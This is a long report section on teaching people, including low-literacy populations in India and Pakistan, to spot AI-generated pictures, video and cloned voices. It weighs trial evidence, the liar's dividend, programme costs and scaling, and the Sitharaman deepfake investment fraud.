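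### Lessons about flaws in pictures

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on AI-generated pictures. They recruited 1,200 Americans online and randomly assigned them to one of the lessons or to no lesson. One group read tips on what to look for, such as merged fingers, skin that looks too perfect or impossible shadows. A second group read the same tips, each with a picture showing the error. A third played a game that gave them 30 seconds to click on the error in each picture. A fourth judged five real and five fake pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. The last group read a paragraph about how AI learns to make pictures.

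Everyone then judged 15 new pictures, ten of them fake. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 600 other Americans. The table shows the results straight after the lessons. The d′ values, which measure how well people tell real from fake, are calculated from the group averages.

| Lesson | Fakes spotted (first / second study) | Real pictures recognised (first / second study) | d′ (first / second study) |
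|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% / 68.5% | 84.0% / 83.3% | 1.28 / 1.45 |
| Written tips | 68.8% / 79.8% | 83.0% / 77.7% | 1.44 / 1.59 |
| Tips with example pictures | 74.3% / 81.1% | 80.0% / 83.1% | 1.49 / 1.84 |
| Game | 65.7% / 77.7% | 81.4% / 74.8% | 1.30 / 1.43 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% / 69.2% | 84.3% / 85.0% | 1.26 / 1.54 |
| How AI makes pictures | 64.5% / 71.8% | 84.0% / 80.2% | 1.37 / 1.43 |

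Tips with example pictures worked best, raising the share of fakes people spotted by about 13 percentage points in both studies. It is less clear that the gain lasts. Two weeks later, no lesson had a significant effect in the first study, but in the second, people who had seen the example pictures still spotted more fakes (77.5%, compared with 68.9% without a lesson).

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real pictures, but the evidence for this is weaker than that suggests. In the first study, people who saw the example pictures recognised 80.0% of real pictures, compared with 84.0% for people without a lesson. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of one, which is inconclusive under the researchers' own analysis plan. In the second study, recognition of real pictures barely fell after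 that lesson, but it fell significantly after the game, whose players became more inclined to call pictures fake without getting better at telling real from fake.

A fall of four points would matter if it were real. If 50 of every 1,000 pictures were fake, then on the first study's figures the illustrated tips would lead people to believe about six fewer fakes and doubt about 38 more real pictures. On the second study's figures, people would also believe about six fewer fakes, but would doubt only two more real pictures. A funder would need a larger trial to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

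Including real pictures in the lesson may help people keep trusting them. The feedback group saw equal numbers of real and fake pictures and, in both studies, recognised more real pictures than any other group, although it got little or no better at spotting fakes. In an earlier experiment on AI-generated faces, training improved people's accuracy by nearly 20 points on fakes but lowered it by five points on real faces. According to Geissler and colleagues, the researchers who ran that experiment suspected that the lack of real faces in the training caused the drop.

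Kamali and colleagues tested a 30-minute lesson that an expert taught to 32 American intelligence analysts over a video link. The lesson included 50 fake pictures and seven real ones. The analysts judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 after it, and half of them took the two sets in reverse order. Accuracy rose by nine points from 72%, with a plausible range of 3 to 15 points. It rose by 14 points on real pictures, which implies a rise of only about four points on fakes.

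That is the opposite of the usual side effect, but the trial was small. It also had no untrained group, so some of the gain could come from having already judged 40 pictures. Such practice is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since Geissler's untrained group did no better when retested. The analysts had unlimited time and a desktop screen, and two thirds had some experience in digital forensics.

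Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, call training on specific flaws "largely ineffective" and instead teach people to use their overall impression of a face. According to UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, this raised accuracy by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour, and a second team in Canada got a similar improvement. But the training used only faces from one generator, StyleGAN, and Dawel says the team still has to find out whether it works on faces from others.

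The studies may disagree because they used different kinds of images. StyleGAN portraits have few visible errors, whereas Geissler and Kamali used whole scenes, with hands, shadows and objects that newer software can get wrong. Teaching people to look for flaws probably helps when the fakes contain those flaws. Trainers would have to collect new examples regularly, because a lesson that worked last year may no longer work.

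These studies provide little evidence about people with low literacy. About 86% of Geissler's participants had been to college, and only one had no more than primary schooling. The illustrated lesson would still be easy to adapt, because an instructor can hold up a printed picture and point to the error. Some tips depend on background knowledge, though. The example of an unlikely scene was a fake image of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, which seems unlikely only to people who know how popes dress.

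### Video and voices

Fewer trials cover video and audio. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study of AI-generated video and audio that falsely depicted politicians. Written information and an interactive game both made people better at spotting the fakes. This is encouraging because these formats matter most to people who read little. But people may already know how a politician talks and what they stand for, so the result may not apply to clips of strangers.

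Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, compared a warning about deepfakes, tips for spotting them, and both together, presenting each as text, an infographic or a video to people in the United States. The tips improved detection. A week later, accuracy was high in all the groups, so the advantage of the tips may have disappeared, perhaps because everyone had practised on the first test. The video format raised people's opinion of their own AI skills the most, but a higher opinion does not necessarily mean better detection.

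Warnings do little to help people spot deepfakes when they watch videos as they normally would. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* reports that 78.4% of people who had been warned still failed to identify the one manipulated video among several. When asked to pick the fake, participants chose a genuine video more often than the manipulated one.

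The evidence that training helps people detect fake voices is also modest. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved detection only slightly. In a smaller study, undergraduates took a short module on pitch, pauses, breathing, sound quality and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". They then gave fewer "unsure" answers and did better on recordings they had been unsure about. Sun and colleagues conclude that such training reduces uncertainty but is not enough for reliable detection.

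Practice helps a little. In the voice game run by Müller and Choong, players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Practice may not explain all of the four-point gain, because most players had left by round 50 and those who kept playing may have been better to begin with.

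Dialect may be a more useful clue for villagers than breathing or consonants. Sun and colleagues explain that voice-conversion software usually copies the target voice's general sound and average rhythm, but does not reliably copy its accent. Speech software can also produce an odd accent on rare words. A mother may therefore notice that a caller who sounds like her son pronounces the name of the village like a newsreader. But this clue may disappear as the software improves, and a correct accent does not prove that a caller is genuine.

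### The Lahore deepfake trial

One registered trial addresses deepfakes among people with low digital literacy directly. Ali, Qazi and Raza (2023), in *Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations*, planned to recruit 2,800 people in Lahore, 700 in each group, between September 2023 and February 2024. Ali and Qazi also ran the earlier Lahore trial of a short video with feedback. The new trial has four lessons:

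- an accuracy nudge, which also tells people that deepfakes exist
- tips for spotting fake news, including deepfakes
- psychological inoculation, which shows people different types of misinformation and the strategies behind them
- instruction in how to use a fact-checking service

In the first stage of the trial, the researchers compare people who receive the nudge with people who don't. They then tell everyone which stories were true and give the control group the nudge as well. In the second stage, they test the other three lessons. By then everyone has had the nudge and corrections, so this stage measures what a lesson adds to those, not what it would achieve alone. A lesson could therefore show no effect in this stage and still help someone who has had no training.

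The first stage also combines a nudge with a warning about deepfakes, so if people become more doubtful, the trial cannot show which of the two caused it. The main outcome, the share of stories that people correctly call true or false, could hide a rise in general doubt unless the researchers also report the results for true and false stories separately.

With 700 people in each group, the trial would very probably detect a gain of 0.2 SD and have a good chance of detecting 0.15 SD, about the size of the gain from feedback in the earlier Lahore trial. But no results appear to be public as of December 2026. The registry entry, last updated in January 2024, still lists the trial as ongoing and links to no papers or data. *Deepfake Defense*, by Munir, Sajjad and colleagues, describes an Urdu dataset that members of the team have published for training software to detect fake audio, but this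 doesn't show whether people can learn to detect it.

The same university has also tested a lesson in which influential community members pass on awareness messages to people with low digital literacy. According to a summary LUMS posted in June 2026, the researchers evaluated the lesson in an experiment, but the summary gives no figures. The approach makes sense where people already take doubtful stories to an elder or an educated relative. It could also spread mistakes quickly, because an elder who tells everyone that "these voices are all fake now" may do more harm than a flyer with the same message.

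### Warnings that cast doubt on genuine recordings

Simple warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos as well as fake ones. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in two online experiments with Americans in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. Some participants saw a short warning above a video. It said computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said, but gave no advice on how to spot such fakes.

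In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it. People could not tell the two apart, with or without the warning. As with the perfectly cloned voices described earlier, the warning only made people more suspicious. It increased their belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video.

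The second experiment used a genuine 2002 video of Mitt Romney, a Republican politician, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among the 1,925 participants, 34.6% of those who saw a warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. The warning, a general statement about technology, also caused a 14-percentage-point drop in the share of participants who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

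Ternovski and colleagues caution that their result does not apply to every way of informing people. The warning they tested was alarming, offered no method for spotting fakes, and appeared right above the video. A lesson given weeks earlier, with practice on real recordings, might have a different effect. The results with the intelligence analysts suggest that training can even increase trust in genuine pictures.

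Not telling people about deepfakes also has a downside. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), an aid worker said that people in Bangladesh have long manipulated pictures to harm others, yet most people don't know that deepfakes can exist. Participants linked this lack of knowledge to widespread belief in manipulated content and delays in responding to the harm. A woman whose neighbours have never heard of deepfakes will struggle to convince them that a degrading video of her is fake. For people like her, a warning that makes everyone a little more doubtful could be worthwhile.

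So trainers should tell people that deepfakes exist and what they can do about them. "This voice could be a copy, so ring the person" gives the listener a way to find out, while "Voices can be copied" only raises a doubt. Specific advice can still have side effects. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, found that tips about AI-generated pictures helped people judge headlines, but Geissler and colleagues note that the tips also made people worse at recognising real pictures.

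Even untrained people doubt many genuine recordings in tests, so Müller and Choong recommend that awareness campaigns teach detection and also address excessive doubt.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about recordings helps people who have something to hide, because they can dismiss true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. In September 2025, Donald Trump said that a video of items being thrown out of the White House was AI, after his own team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press headline in the references of *CivicBench* (2026).

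*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with over 15,000 Americans. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. In the statement, the politician either stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days or accused opponents of an attack, to rally supporters.

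Both kinds of statement worked against written reports, and helped the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, by the same researchers, reports that opposition to the politician fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. The statements mostly failed against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media.

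The failure against video is reassuring, but it may not last. People may have believed the videos because they thought convincing fakes were rare, and the researchers expect that the problem may grow as people learn more about deepfakes. Verification training could contribute to this by teaching people that convincing fakes are easy to make, which is the fact the liar relies on. In Sudan, the politician dismissed a genuine recording by arguing that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's, which is close to what people would learn in an awareness lesson. Most of the replies that Mohamed examined rejected the excuse, but a less notorious speaker might have been believed.

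The experiments did not test audio, which matters most to people who rely on voice notes. A voice recording has fewer clues to whether it is real than a video does, so denials might be more convincing. Schiff and colleagues mention an American mayor, Jim Fouts, who called recordings of offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes" even though experts had confirmed they were authentic.

The stakes extend beyond elections. Suppose a villager who cannot write a complaint records an official asking for a bribe. The recording may be the villager's only evidence, and if the neighbours have learned that any voice can be fake, the official can easily claim this one is. Schiff and colleagues also describe how a false claim that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped provoke an attempted coup.

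### What a trainer should measure

A trainer can detect this side effect only by testing people on genuine recordings, including ones they need to believe, such as a vaccination reminder, a flood warning or a call on a bad line from a relative who really needs help. Comparing trained and untrained people on d′ (skill) and c (suspicion) then shows whether the lesson changed their skill, their suspicion or both.

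The trainer should decide beforehand how much loss of trust is acceptable. If the limit is five percentage points, a trial needs about 230 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless lesson stays within it, assuming scores vary as much as they did in Geissler's first study. It needs more people if it assigns whole villages to groups.

A separate question can test for the liar's dividend. All participants hear a genuine recording of a public figure, and half also hear that person claim that AI made it. If the denial convinces more trained people than untrained ones, the training has made it easier for liars to disown real recordings. Ideally, trained people would ask for independent evidence, such as accounts from others who were present, before accepting or dismissing the denial.

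Trainers should also ask people how sure they are of their answers. Xue and colleagues found that people who overestimated their ability to recognise AI video were also more willing to share videos. That is only a correlation, but a lesson could lead people to share more fakes if it raises their confidence more than their accuracy, as the video format may have done in Huang and Hu's study.

If the lesson teaches calling back, the test should measure whether people do it. With participants' consent, trainers could call them a few weeks later from an unfamiliar number and play a relative's cloned voice making a harmless request, such as for a code word. In other calls, the real relative would make the same request from a borrowed phone. Trainers would count how many people rang the relative's saved number before responding to the request, and how many real relatives eventually got the code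 word. The calls should not involve money or pretend that anyone is in danger.

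## Reach, cost and fading effects at the scale of a population

A trial measures how much a lesson helps the few hundred or few thousand people who take part. A funder also has to estimate what it would do for a million people, who may get it from busier teachers and will then gradually forget it. Multiplying five numbers gives a rough answer:

protection = people offered the programme × share who take part × effect × years the effect lasts × share of harmful messages the skill applies to

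The result is in SD-years, where one SD-year is a gain of one standard deviation (SD) in discernment for one person for one year. Nobody can convert SD-years into frauds prevented, but planners can use them to compare programmes. An intent-to-treat effect already includes the people who did not attend, so multiplying it by attendance would count their absence twice.

### How quickly the effects fade

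*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that measured how fast the effects of prebunking fade. Some participants also got a second lesson (a booster) eight or nine days after the first. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with untrained people.

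| Lesson | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Short video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text probably did well because it taught one fact and the test was about that fact. The game covered six techniques, which are harder to remember. For the video, the best booster repeated how to spot the technique. A booster that only reminded people of the threat did little better than none (0.26 compared with 0.23). People's memory of the lesson predicted its lasting effect better than their motivation did, so a refresher should repeat the method rather than the warning that fakes are dangerous.

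The evidence on videos is less firm than the table suggests. Maertens and colleagues say in their abstract that a video can work for a month, but in their discussion they say its effect lost significance within two weeks. Some of the team work for Google, which has paid for large prebunking campaigns.

Quizzes can also act as boosters. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier study in which the benefit of a 15-minute game wore off within two months, but lasted three months among people who took repeated tests. A programme could therefore use a recorded phone quiz both to measure people's skill and to refresh it. Trials with several tests may also exaggerate how long a lesson lasts for people who are not tested again.

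The effects of other kinds of lesson and correction fade at very different speeds. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that still improved people's beliefs two weeks later, and others in the United States, Great Britain and Canada whose effects disappeared within weeks. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) reports that boosters have made effects last for at least 44 days, but that providing them regularly on a large scale would be expensive.

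The Bihar course lasted longer than any of these. The pupils' gain fell from 0.32 to 0.26 SD over about four months. If it kept fading at that rate, about 54% of the original gain would remain after a year, and the total benefit over that year would equal about nine months at the original gain. The 0.26 SD estimate is uncertain, so the gain may not have faded at all, or it may have been halving every four months, in which case the first year's benefit would equal only about five months at the original gain.

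### Three options for a million people

The next table applies the formula to a classroom course, an hour-long home visit and a short online video, and counts only the first year. It combines trial results with four assumptions:

- Half of the harmful messages people receive are false claims that they can judge by their content. The other half depend on who seems to be speaking, like a cloned voice asking for money, and these lessons do not help with them.
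- A home visit costs $3 per staff hour, including travel and supervision.
- A video costs five cents per view, and a fifth of the people who are shown it watch it, as in the first YouTube campaign.
- The video's effect fades as in the Maertens experiment, which makes the first year worth about 0.3 years at full strength.

| | Classroom course | Home visit | Online video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People offered it | 1,000,000 pupils | 1,000,000 adults | 1,000,000 adults |
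| Share who take part | Already in the effect | Nearly all | 13% (65% are online, and a fifth of those watch) |
| Effect | 0.32 SD | 0 to 0.1 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Years at full strength | 0.75 | 0.75 at best | 0.3 |
| Share of harmful messages covered | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Protection, in SD-years | 120,000 | 0 to 37,500 | 2,500 |
| Cost | $4.84 million | $3 million | $6,500 |
| Cost per SD-year | $40 | $80 at best | $2.60 |

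The home visit is the easiest option to rule out. A million one-hour visits would take about 550 people working full time for a year. The best estimate of the visits' benefit, from Badrinathan's trial in Gaya, is zero. Even if the benefit were the largest consistent with the trial's results, the visits would cost twice as much per SD-year as the course.

The video's low estimated cost per SD-year relies on results from YouTube users in other countries, who took a quiz about manipulation techniques. That is an easier test than judging messages. The study of 129,710 Indian YouTube users found no consistent improvement. If an Indian video raised correct answers by only one percentage point, it would still be cheap, at about $17 per SD-year, but the million people would gain only about 400 SD-years in total, compared with 120,000 from the course. Videos may be worth buying as an addition to teaching,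 but they cannot replace it.

Amar and colleagues estimate that the course would cost under $1 a pupil if existing public school teachers taught it, excluding the one-off cost of writing the lessons. At $1, it would cost about $8 per SD-year if it worked as well as in the trial. But the trial avoided these teachers because of absenteeism. Suppose half of the pupils are present on a typical day, as in the 2022 survey of Bihar's schools, and teachers skip one session in four. The average pupil would then get 1.5 sessions instead of the 2.97 in the trial. If the benefit shrank in proportion, it would be 0.16 SD. It could well shrink more, since pupils who came to only one session made no detectable gains.

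A ministry would still get better value from the cheap version than from the full one as long as the cheap version kept more than about a fifth of the full version's effect, or 0.07 SD.

Hiring enough outside teachers for everyone would also be difficult. In Bihar, 50 teachers taught about 6,800 pupils. At that ratio, reaching a million at once would take about 7,400 teachers, or 2,500 if each taught three rounds a year. DataLEADS chose its 50 from 400 applicants, so an equally selective ministry would need about 59,000 applicants for the 7,400 posts. Adult courses may need even more staff. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes Learn to Discern, a programme in Ukraine in which more than 400 trainers taught 15,000 citizens. At the Ukrainian ratio, a million people would need about 27,000 trainers.

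The course's other weakness is that it teaches teenagers, while adults probably receive most of the scam calls and political clips. If one parent per pupil gained 0.27 SD, as in Bihar, and that gain faded at the same rate as the pupils' gain, the total would rise from 120,000 to about 220,000 SD-years and the cost per SD-year would fall to $22. But the parents' gain was reliable only for health statements, so a funder mainly worried about fraud should not count it.

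The benefit depends as much on the share of harmful messages that the skill covers as on any other number in the formula. If cloned voices and impostors, which the skill does not cover, caused 90% of the harm, the course would provide only 24,000 SD-years. Adding practice in calling people back might raise the share for little extra money. Raising it from 50% to 75% would add as much benefit as raising the effect from 0.32 to 0.48 SD, which few lessons could achieve.

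### When a government takes over

Education trials in Kenya and India show that a programme that works in a trial can lose its effect when a government runs it. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) followed 192 public primary schools in 2010 and 2011. A third got an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract from World Vision, a charity, another third got one on an identical contract from the education ministry, and the rest got none. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and by roughly zero in the ministry's.

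Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. During the trial, the ministry began hiring 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Bold and colleagues think the dispute weakened the contract's incentive because teachers no longer believed that keeping their jobs depended on their work. The ministry also visited its schools less often and paid its teachers later, and pupils learned less where pay was late. The best results in the trial, 0.4 SD, came where teachers were well paid and supervised by trained parents. The ministry did not include the more successful features in its national programme.

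In India, the charity Pratham groups children by reading level rather than grade. Its volunteers had achieved large gains with this method outside school hours. Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues (2016), in *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention*, tested it inside government schools. In Bihar and Uttarakhand, the teachers liked the training but did not adopt the method. Two later designs worked. In Haryana, government staff trained by Pratham supported the teachers, and language scores rose by 0.15 SD. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's volunteers ran 40 days of camps during school hours and more camps in the summer, and scores rose by 0.70 SD.

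The whole process took ten years and several rounds of trials, according to the American Economic Association. Pratham (2026) reports that its work with district governments has reached 13,000 teachers and 220,000 children, and that arithmetic improved significantly in some districts but only modestly among older primary pupils in Khunti.

Reading is also easier to teach at scale than verification, because schools already have to teach it. A Scroll.in article by a co-author of the Bihar trial cites a report that found India had no dedicated money for media literacy, inadequate teacher training and no coordinated policy.

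Politicians and officials may also oppose the programme once it is large enough to affect them. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (2016), by the same team as the reading trials, describes an anti-corruption reform in Bihar that covered 33 million people. Local officials who stood to lose income lobbied the state government, which cancelled the reform before the researchers could show that it had reduced corruption. A course that teaches people to question political clips could provoke similar opposition, which may be a reason to begin with clips about health and fraud.

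The same paper cites an analysis of more than 400 trials in which programmes run by charities or researchers tended to have larger effects than those run by governments. A ministry should therefore plan for an effect smaller than 0.32 SD and test its own version before expanding it. It could randomly assign some villages to its own teachers, some to hired teachers and some to no course.

### What yearly refreshers would cost

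Tips about flaws in AI-generated recordings go out of date as the software improves, so a programme that teaches them needs regular updates. The Bihar course cost about $1.21 per pupil for each of its four sessions. The table assumes that people get one refresher in each of the four years after the first, either a single session of the course or a repeat of the visit or video.

| For a million people | First year | Each later year | Five years |
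|---|---|---|---|
| Course with hired teachers | $4.84 million | $1.21 million | $9.7 million |
| Course with school teachers | Under $1 million | Under $0.25 million | Under $2 million |
| Home visit | $3 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| Online video | $6,500 | $6,500 | $32,500 |

Refreshers would double the five-year cost of the course, but they could be good value. By the earlier estimate, about 0.17 SD of the course's effect would remain after a year. If one session restored the full 0.32 SD, it would add about 56,000 SD-years for $1.21 million, or $22 per SD-year, compared with $40 for the original course. No one has tested a refresher for the Bihar course, and the booster for *Bad News* had no clear effect, so the first step should be to try one in a random half of the villages.

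The table leaves out the cost of new recordings and lesson plans. If these cost $200,000 a year, they would add 20 cents a person to a program that reaches a million people but $20 a person to one that reaches 10,000, so small charities would do better to share one updated set. Advice such as calling back on a known number doesn't go out of date, and a recorded phone message might be enough to remind people of it.

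### People the programme would miss

All these calculations treat the million people as alike, but those who most need help are often the hardest to reach. A school course misses adults and children who leave early. In Bihar, 42% of children drop out before grade 10, so a course in grade 8 would reach more children than one in grade 10. Some who stay in school may struggle with the written material, since only about half of India's grade 5 pupils can read a grade 2 paragraph, and the trial excluded weak readers.

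Language is another limit. Among the pupils' households in Bihar, 43% spoke Hindi, 30% Bhojpuri and 9% Magahi. A recording in standard Hindi would be in the home language of fewer than half of these households, and practice with cloned voices may help little if none of the recordings uses the language or dialect of the learners' relatives. Each extra language adds a fixed cost for translation, recording and testing.

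Phone programmes reach fewer women than men, because messages sent to a household's number often reach the husband. A view on a shared phone also counts as one person, whoever was watching. A spoken lesson at meetings of Jeevika, the agency behind the Bihar course, could reach many women who have no phone. That would take staff time, and it needs its own trial because the Bihar evidence is about teenagers in a classroom.

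### Signs that a scaled programme is failing

Whoever pays for the programme should look for these signs at least once a year, in a random sample of places and without warning local staff beforehand:

- Reports count people reached or certificates issued, but nobody compares trained people with untrained ones. In a Pratham partnership in Bihar that the Center for Global Development describes, the share of children who could read a story rose by 19.5 percentage points. In other districts it rose by 15.9 points, so most of the gain might have happened anyway.
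- Teachers praise the training, but observers find them giving their usual lessons.
- Salaries arrive late, or supervisors stop visiting.
- The average pupil gets fewer than two sessions.
- Belief in genuine messages falls by more than the limit that the organisers set at the start.
- The gain four months later is less than half of what it was just after the course.
- Learners spot last year's fakes but miss those from current software.
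- Women, early leavers or speakers of smaller languages make up a much smaller share of the learners than of the district.
- Officials remove examples that embarrass a party or a local business.

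## Deciding how much to leave to the user

Even a good course that reaches a million people will leave many of them vulnerable to a convincing fake, so an official also has to decide who else should try to stop the fakes. A long-running Indian fraud illustrates the options. It uses videos made with AI in which Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, appears to recommend an investment that would make anybody rich within weeks, though she never endorsed it.

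### The 22,000-rupee investment

The offer in fake videos of Indian finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman hardly changes. Bharat Express' *PIB Debunks Deepfake Video Of Nirmala Sitharaman Promoting Fake Investment Scheme* describes one with fake speech over existing footage, which promised 2 million rupees a month for a deposit of 22,000 rupees (roughly $230). In April 2026, the promise was 550,000 rupees within a week for the same deposit, according to Lokmat Times' *PIB Fact Check flags fake AI video of FM Sitharaman* (2026). News On AIR's *Govt debunks fake AI-generated video falsely linking FM Nirmala Sitharaman* (2026) reported a May version that promised 300,000 rupees a month from a scheme named "Quantum AI". By August, the promise was 550,000 rupees every week, according to News On AIR's *Government refutes fake video of FM Sitharaman promoting investment scheme* (2026).

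The warnings come from the Fact Check Unit of the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the Indian government's press office. Between 7 January and 22 August 2026, it called videos of this kind fake at least 11 times. In the January notice, which appears in News On AIR's *Govt debunks fake video claiming FM Nirmala Sitharaman promoted investment scheme* (2026), the unit advised people to check financial claims on government portals or with regulators such as the central bank. This advice is sound, but only for people who can read a government website.

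*Senior citizen loses Rs 1.41 cr in fake online trading scheme* (Senjo, 2026) reports that a 63-year-old man in Kozhikode, in south-west India, believed a fake Sitharaman video on Facebook and clicked the link beside it. Between 6 June 2025 and 4 November 2026 he sent the fraudsters 14.1 million rupees (about $150,000) in 30 payments from two bank accounts. All 11 notices came out while he was still sending money.

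He was not the only victim. The newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) describes a housewife and a farmer who each lost about 4.9 million rupees to online fraud, at least one of them after seeing a fake Sitharaman video. Education did not protect a 76-year-old doctor in Hyderabad, who lost 8.6 million rupees to a fake advert in the minister's name, according to the newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

Newspapers report the largest losses, so these cases are a poor guide to how often fraudsters cheat families without savings. Fraudsters also target those families. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) describes Facebook and Instagram adverts in which deepfakes of the prime minister and state chief ministers promote fake welfare schemes. Victims lose money through UPI, India's instant phone payment system.

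### The argument against relying on users

Cases like these support a simple argument for giving up on training as a defence against synthetic media:

1. People cannot reliably tell AI-generated recordings from genuine ones.
2. Training improves their judgement only a little.
3. Training reaches only a small share of those who need it.
4. Platforms, banks and governments can protect people without asking them to judge anything.
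5. Protection should therefore rest with those institutions and not with users.

The claim that institutions can do the job often goes unstated, although the conclusion depends on it.

There is strong evidence that people have trouble detecting cloned voices. In recent tests, listeners mistook roughly two in five for real ones. Urdu speakers did poorly even on fakes made with older software. Munir and colleagues found an AUC (the chance of rating a genuine recording above a fake one) of 0.63, when guessing would give 0.5.

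People can judge a claim without being able to spot a fake. The video promises 550,000 rupees in a week on a deposit of 22,000, or 25 times the deposit. At 6.5% interest, a savings deposit of 22,000 rupees would earn about 1,400 rupees in a whole year. Someone who knows this can reject the video even if the minister's face and voice are flawless, and can reject every other version of the offer for the same reason. A teacher could explain this in ten minutes without any writing.

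The reply is weaker against fake welfare schemes. Indian governments do pay money into the accounts of farmers and poor families, so a video of a chief minister announcing a new payment is plausible. The useful rule here is to suspect anyone who asks for a fee, whatever the scheme is called, because a family should not have to pay a stranger to receive a benefit.

**Small gains.** Critics can point out that most one-off lessons had little or no effect, and that even the Bihar course raised discernment by only 0.32 SD. But a modest average gain can make a large difference to rare mistakes. Suppose a person falls for 5% of scam videos and sees 11 of them. If each video is a separate risk, the chance of falling for at least one is:

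1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%

On the bell-curve model used earlier, a course that moved somebody 0.32 SD away from belief would cut their chance of falling for any one video from 5% to about 2.5%, and their chance of falling for at least one to 24%. A bank that stopped half of the payments would cut the chance of losing money to about the same level. The course and the bank together would cut it to about 13%.

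These figures are too optimistic for two reasons. The risks are not really separate, because someone who sees through one video will probably see through the next. The Bihar gain also may not carry over in full to a video that shows a trusted face. Still, the calculation shows that the small size of the effect is a weak objection on its own, particularly where a second defence exists.

India's government has held 6,650 cyber-security workshops for 1.137 million people, fewer than one Indian in a thousand, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh* (2026). Supporters of training can reply that schools already gather most children, and that the parents of trained pupils in Bihar improved as well. One doubter in a household may be enough to stop a payment. This seems a good argument for families with children at school, but a weaker one for a retired couple living alone.

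In the Sitharaman fraud, the Kozhikode man saw the video on Facebook, where the company could have examined it, and he paid through banks, which had a record of every transfer. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to ask for money over an encrypted call also has to collect it through a payment system. The usual argument for relying on users, that encrypted chats leave few other places to act, is right about a voice note on kidnappers, which no bank or regulator sees either.

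Still, an institution that could act may not. The videos kept returning, and the payments went through 30 times. A ministry that cancelled its lessons because platforms and banks ought to handle fraud would be relying on safeguards that had not yet worked.

The argument therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion. It gives good reason not to make the user the only defence against a loss that would ruin a family, especially when a company can see the fraud happening. But it does not show that training is useless, and it is weak where no institution sees the message. The remaining questions are what each alternative can do and how much reading and effort it requires.

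### Fact-checks that arrive by chat

A fact-checking service can send its findings to people's phones instead of waiting for them to search. EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight* describes the main test of this idea. Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy, Shelley Liu and two other researchers worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check to send South Africans three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months.

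Some people got a text with a one-sentence summary of each story and a link. Others got a podcast of four to eight minutes, in one of three versions. In the "empathetic" version, the presenters acknowledged that worry about loved ones can lead anybody to believe a rumour. A control group received no fact-checks. Most people who received fact-checks could also earn money by answering monthly quiz questions about them.

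At the end, 4,543 people took a survey. Those who had received fact-checks and the matching quizzes were 0.06 SD better at telling true from false among stories Africa Check had not covered. That is about a fifth of the gain in Bihar, and the test had only two true and two false stories. They improved mainly by doubting the false stories more, and their belief in the true ones did not change measurably. They were also 0.11 SD more sceptical of well-known conspiracy theories, but they did not check stories more often. Without the quizzes, the fact-checks had little effect because few people paid attention to them.

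People learned more about the particular stories, and their chance of correctly answering a question about a recent fact-check rose from about 40% to 50%. When scammers keep using the same face and asking for the same deposit, this specific knowledge may be more useful than a small general improvement.

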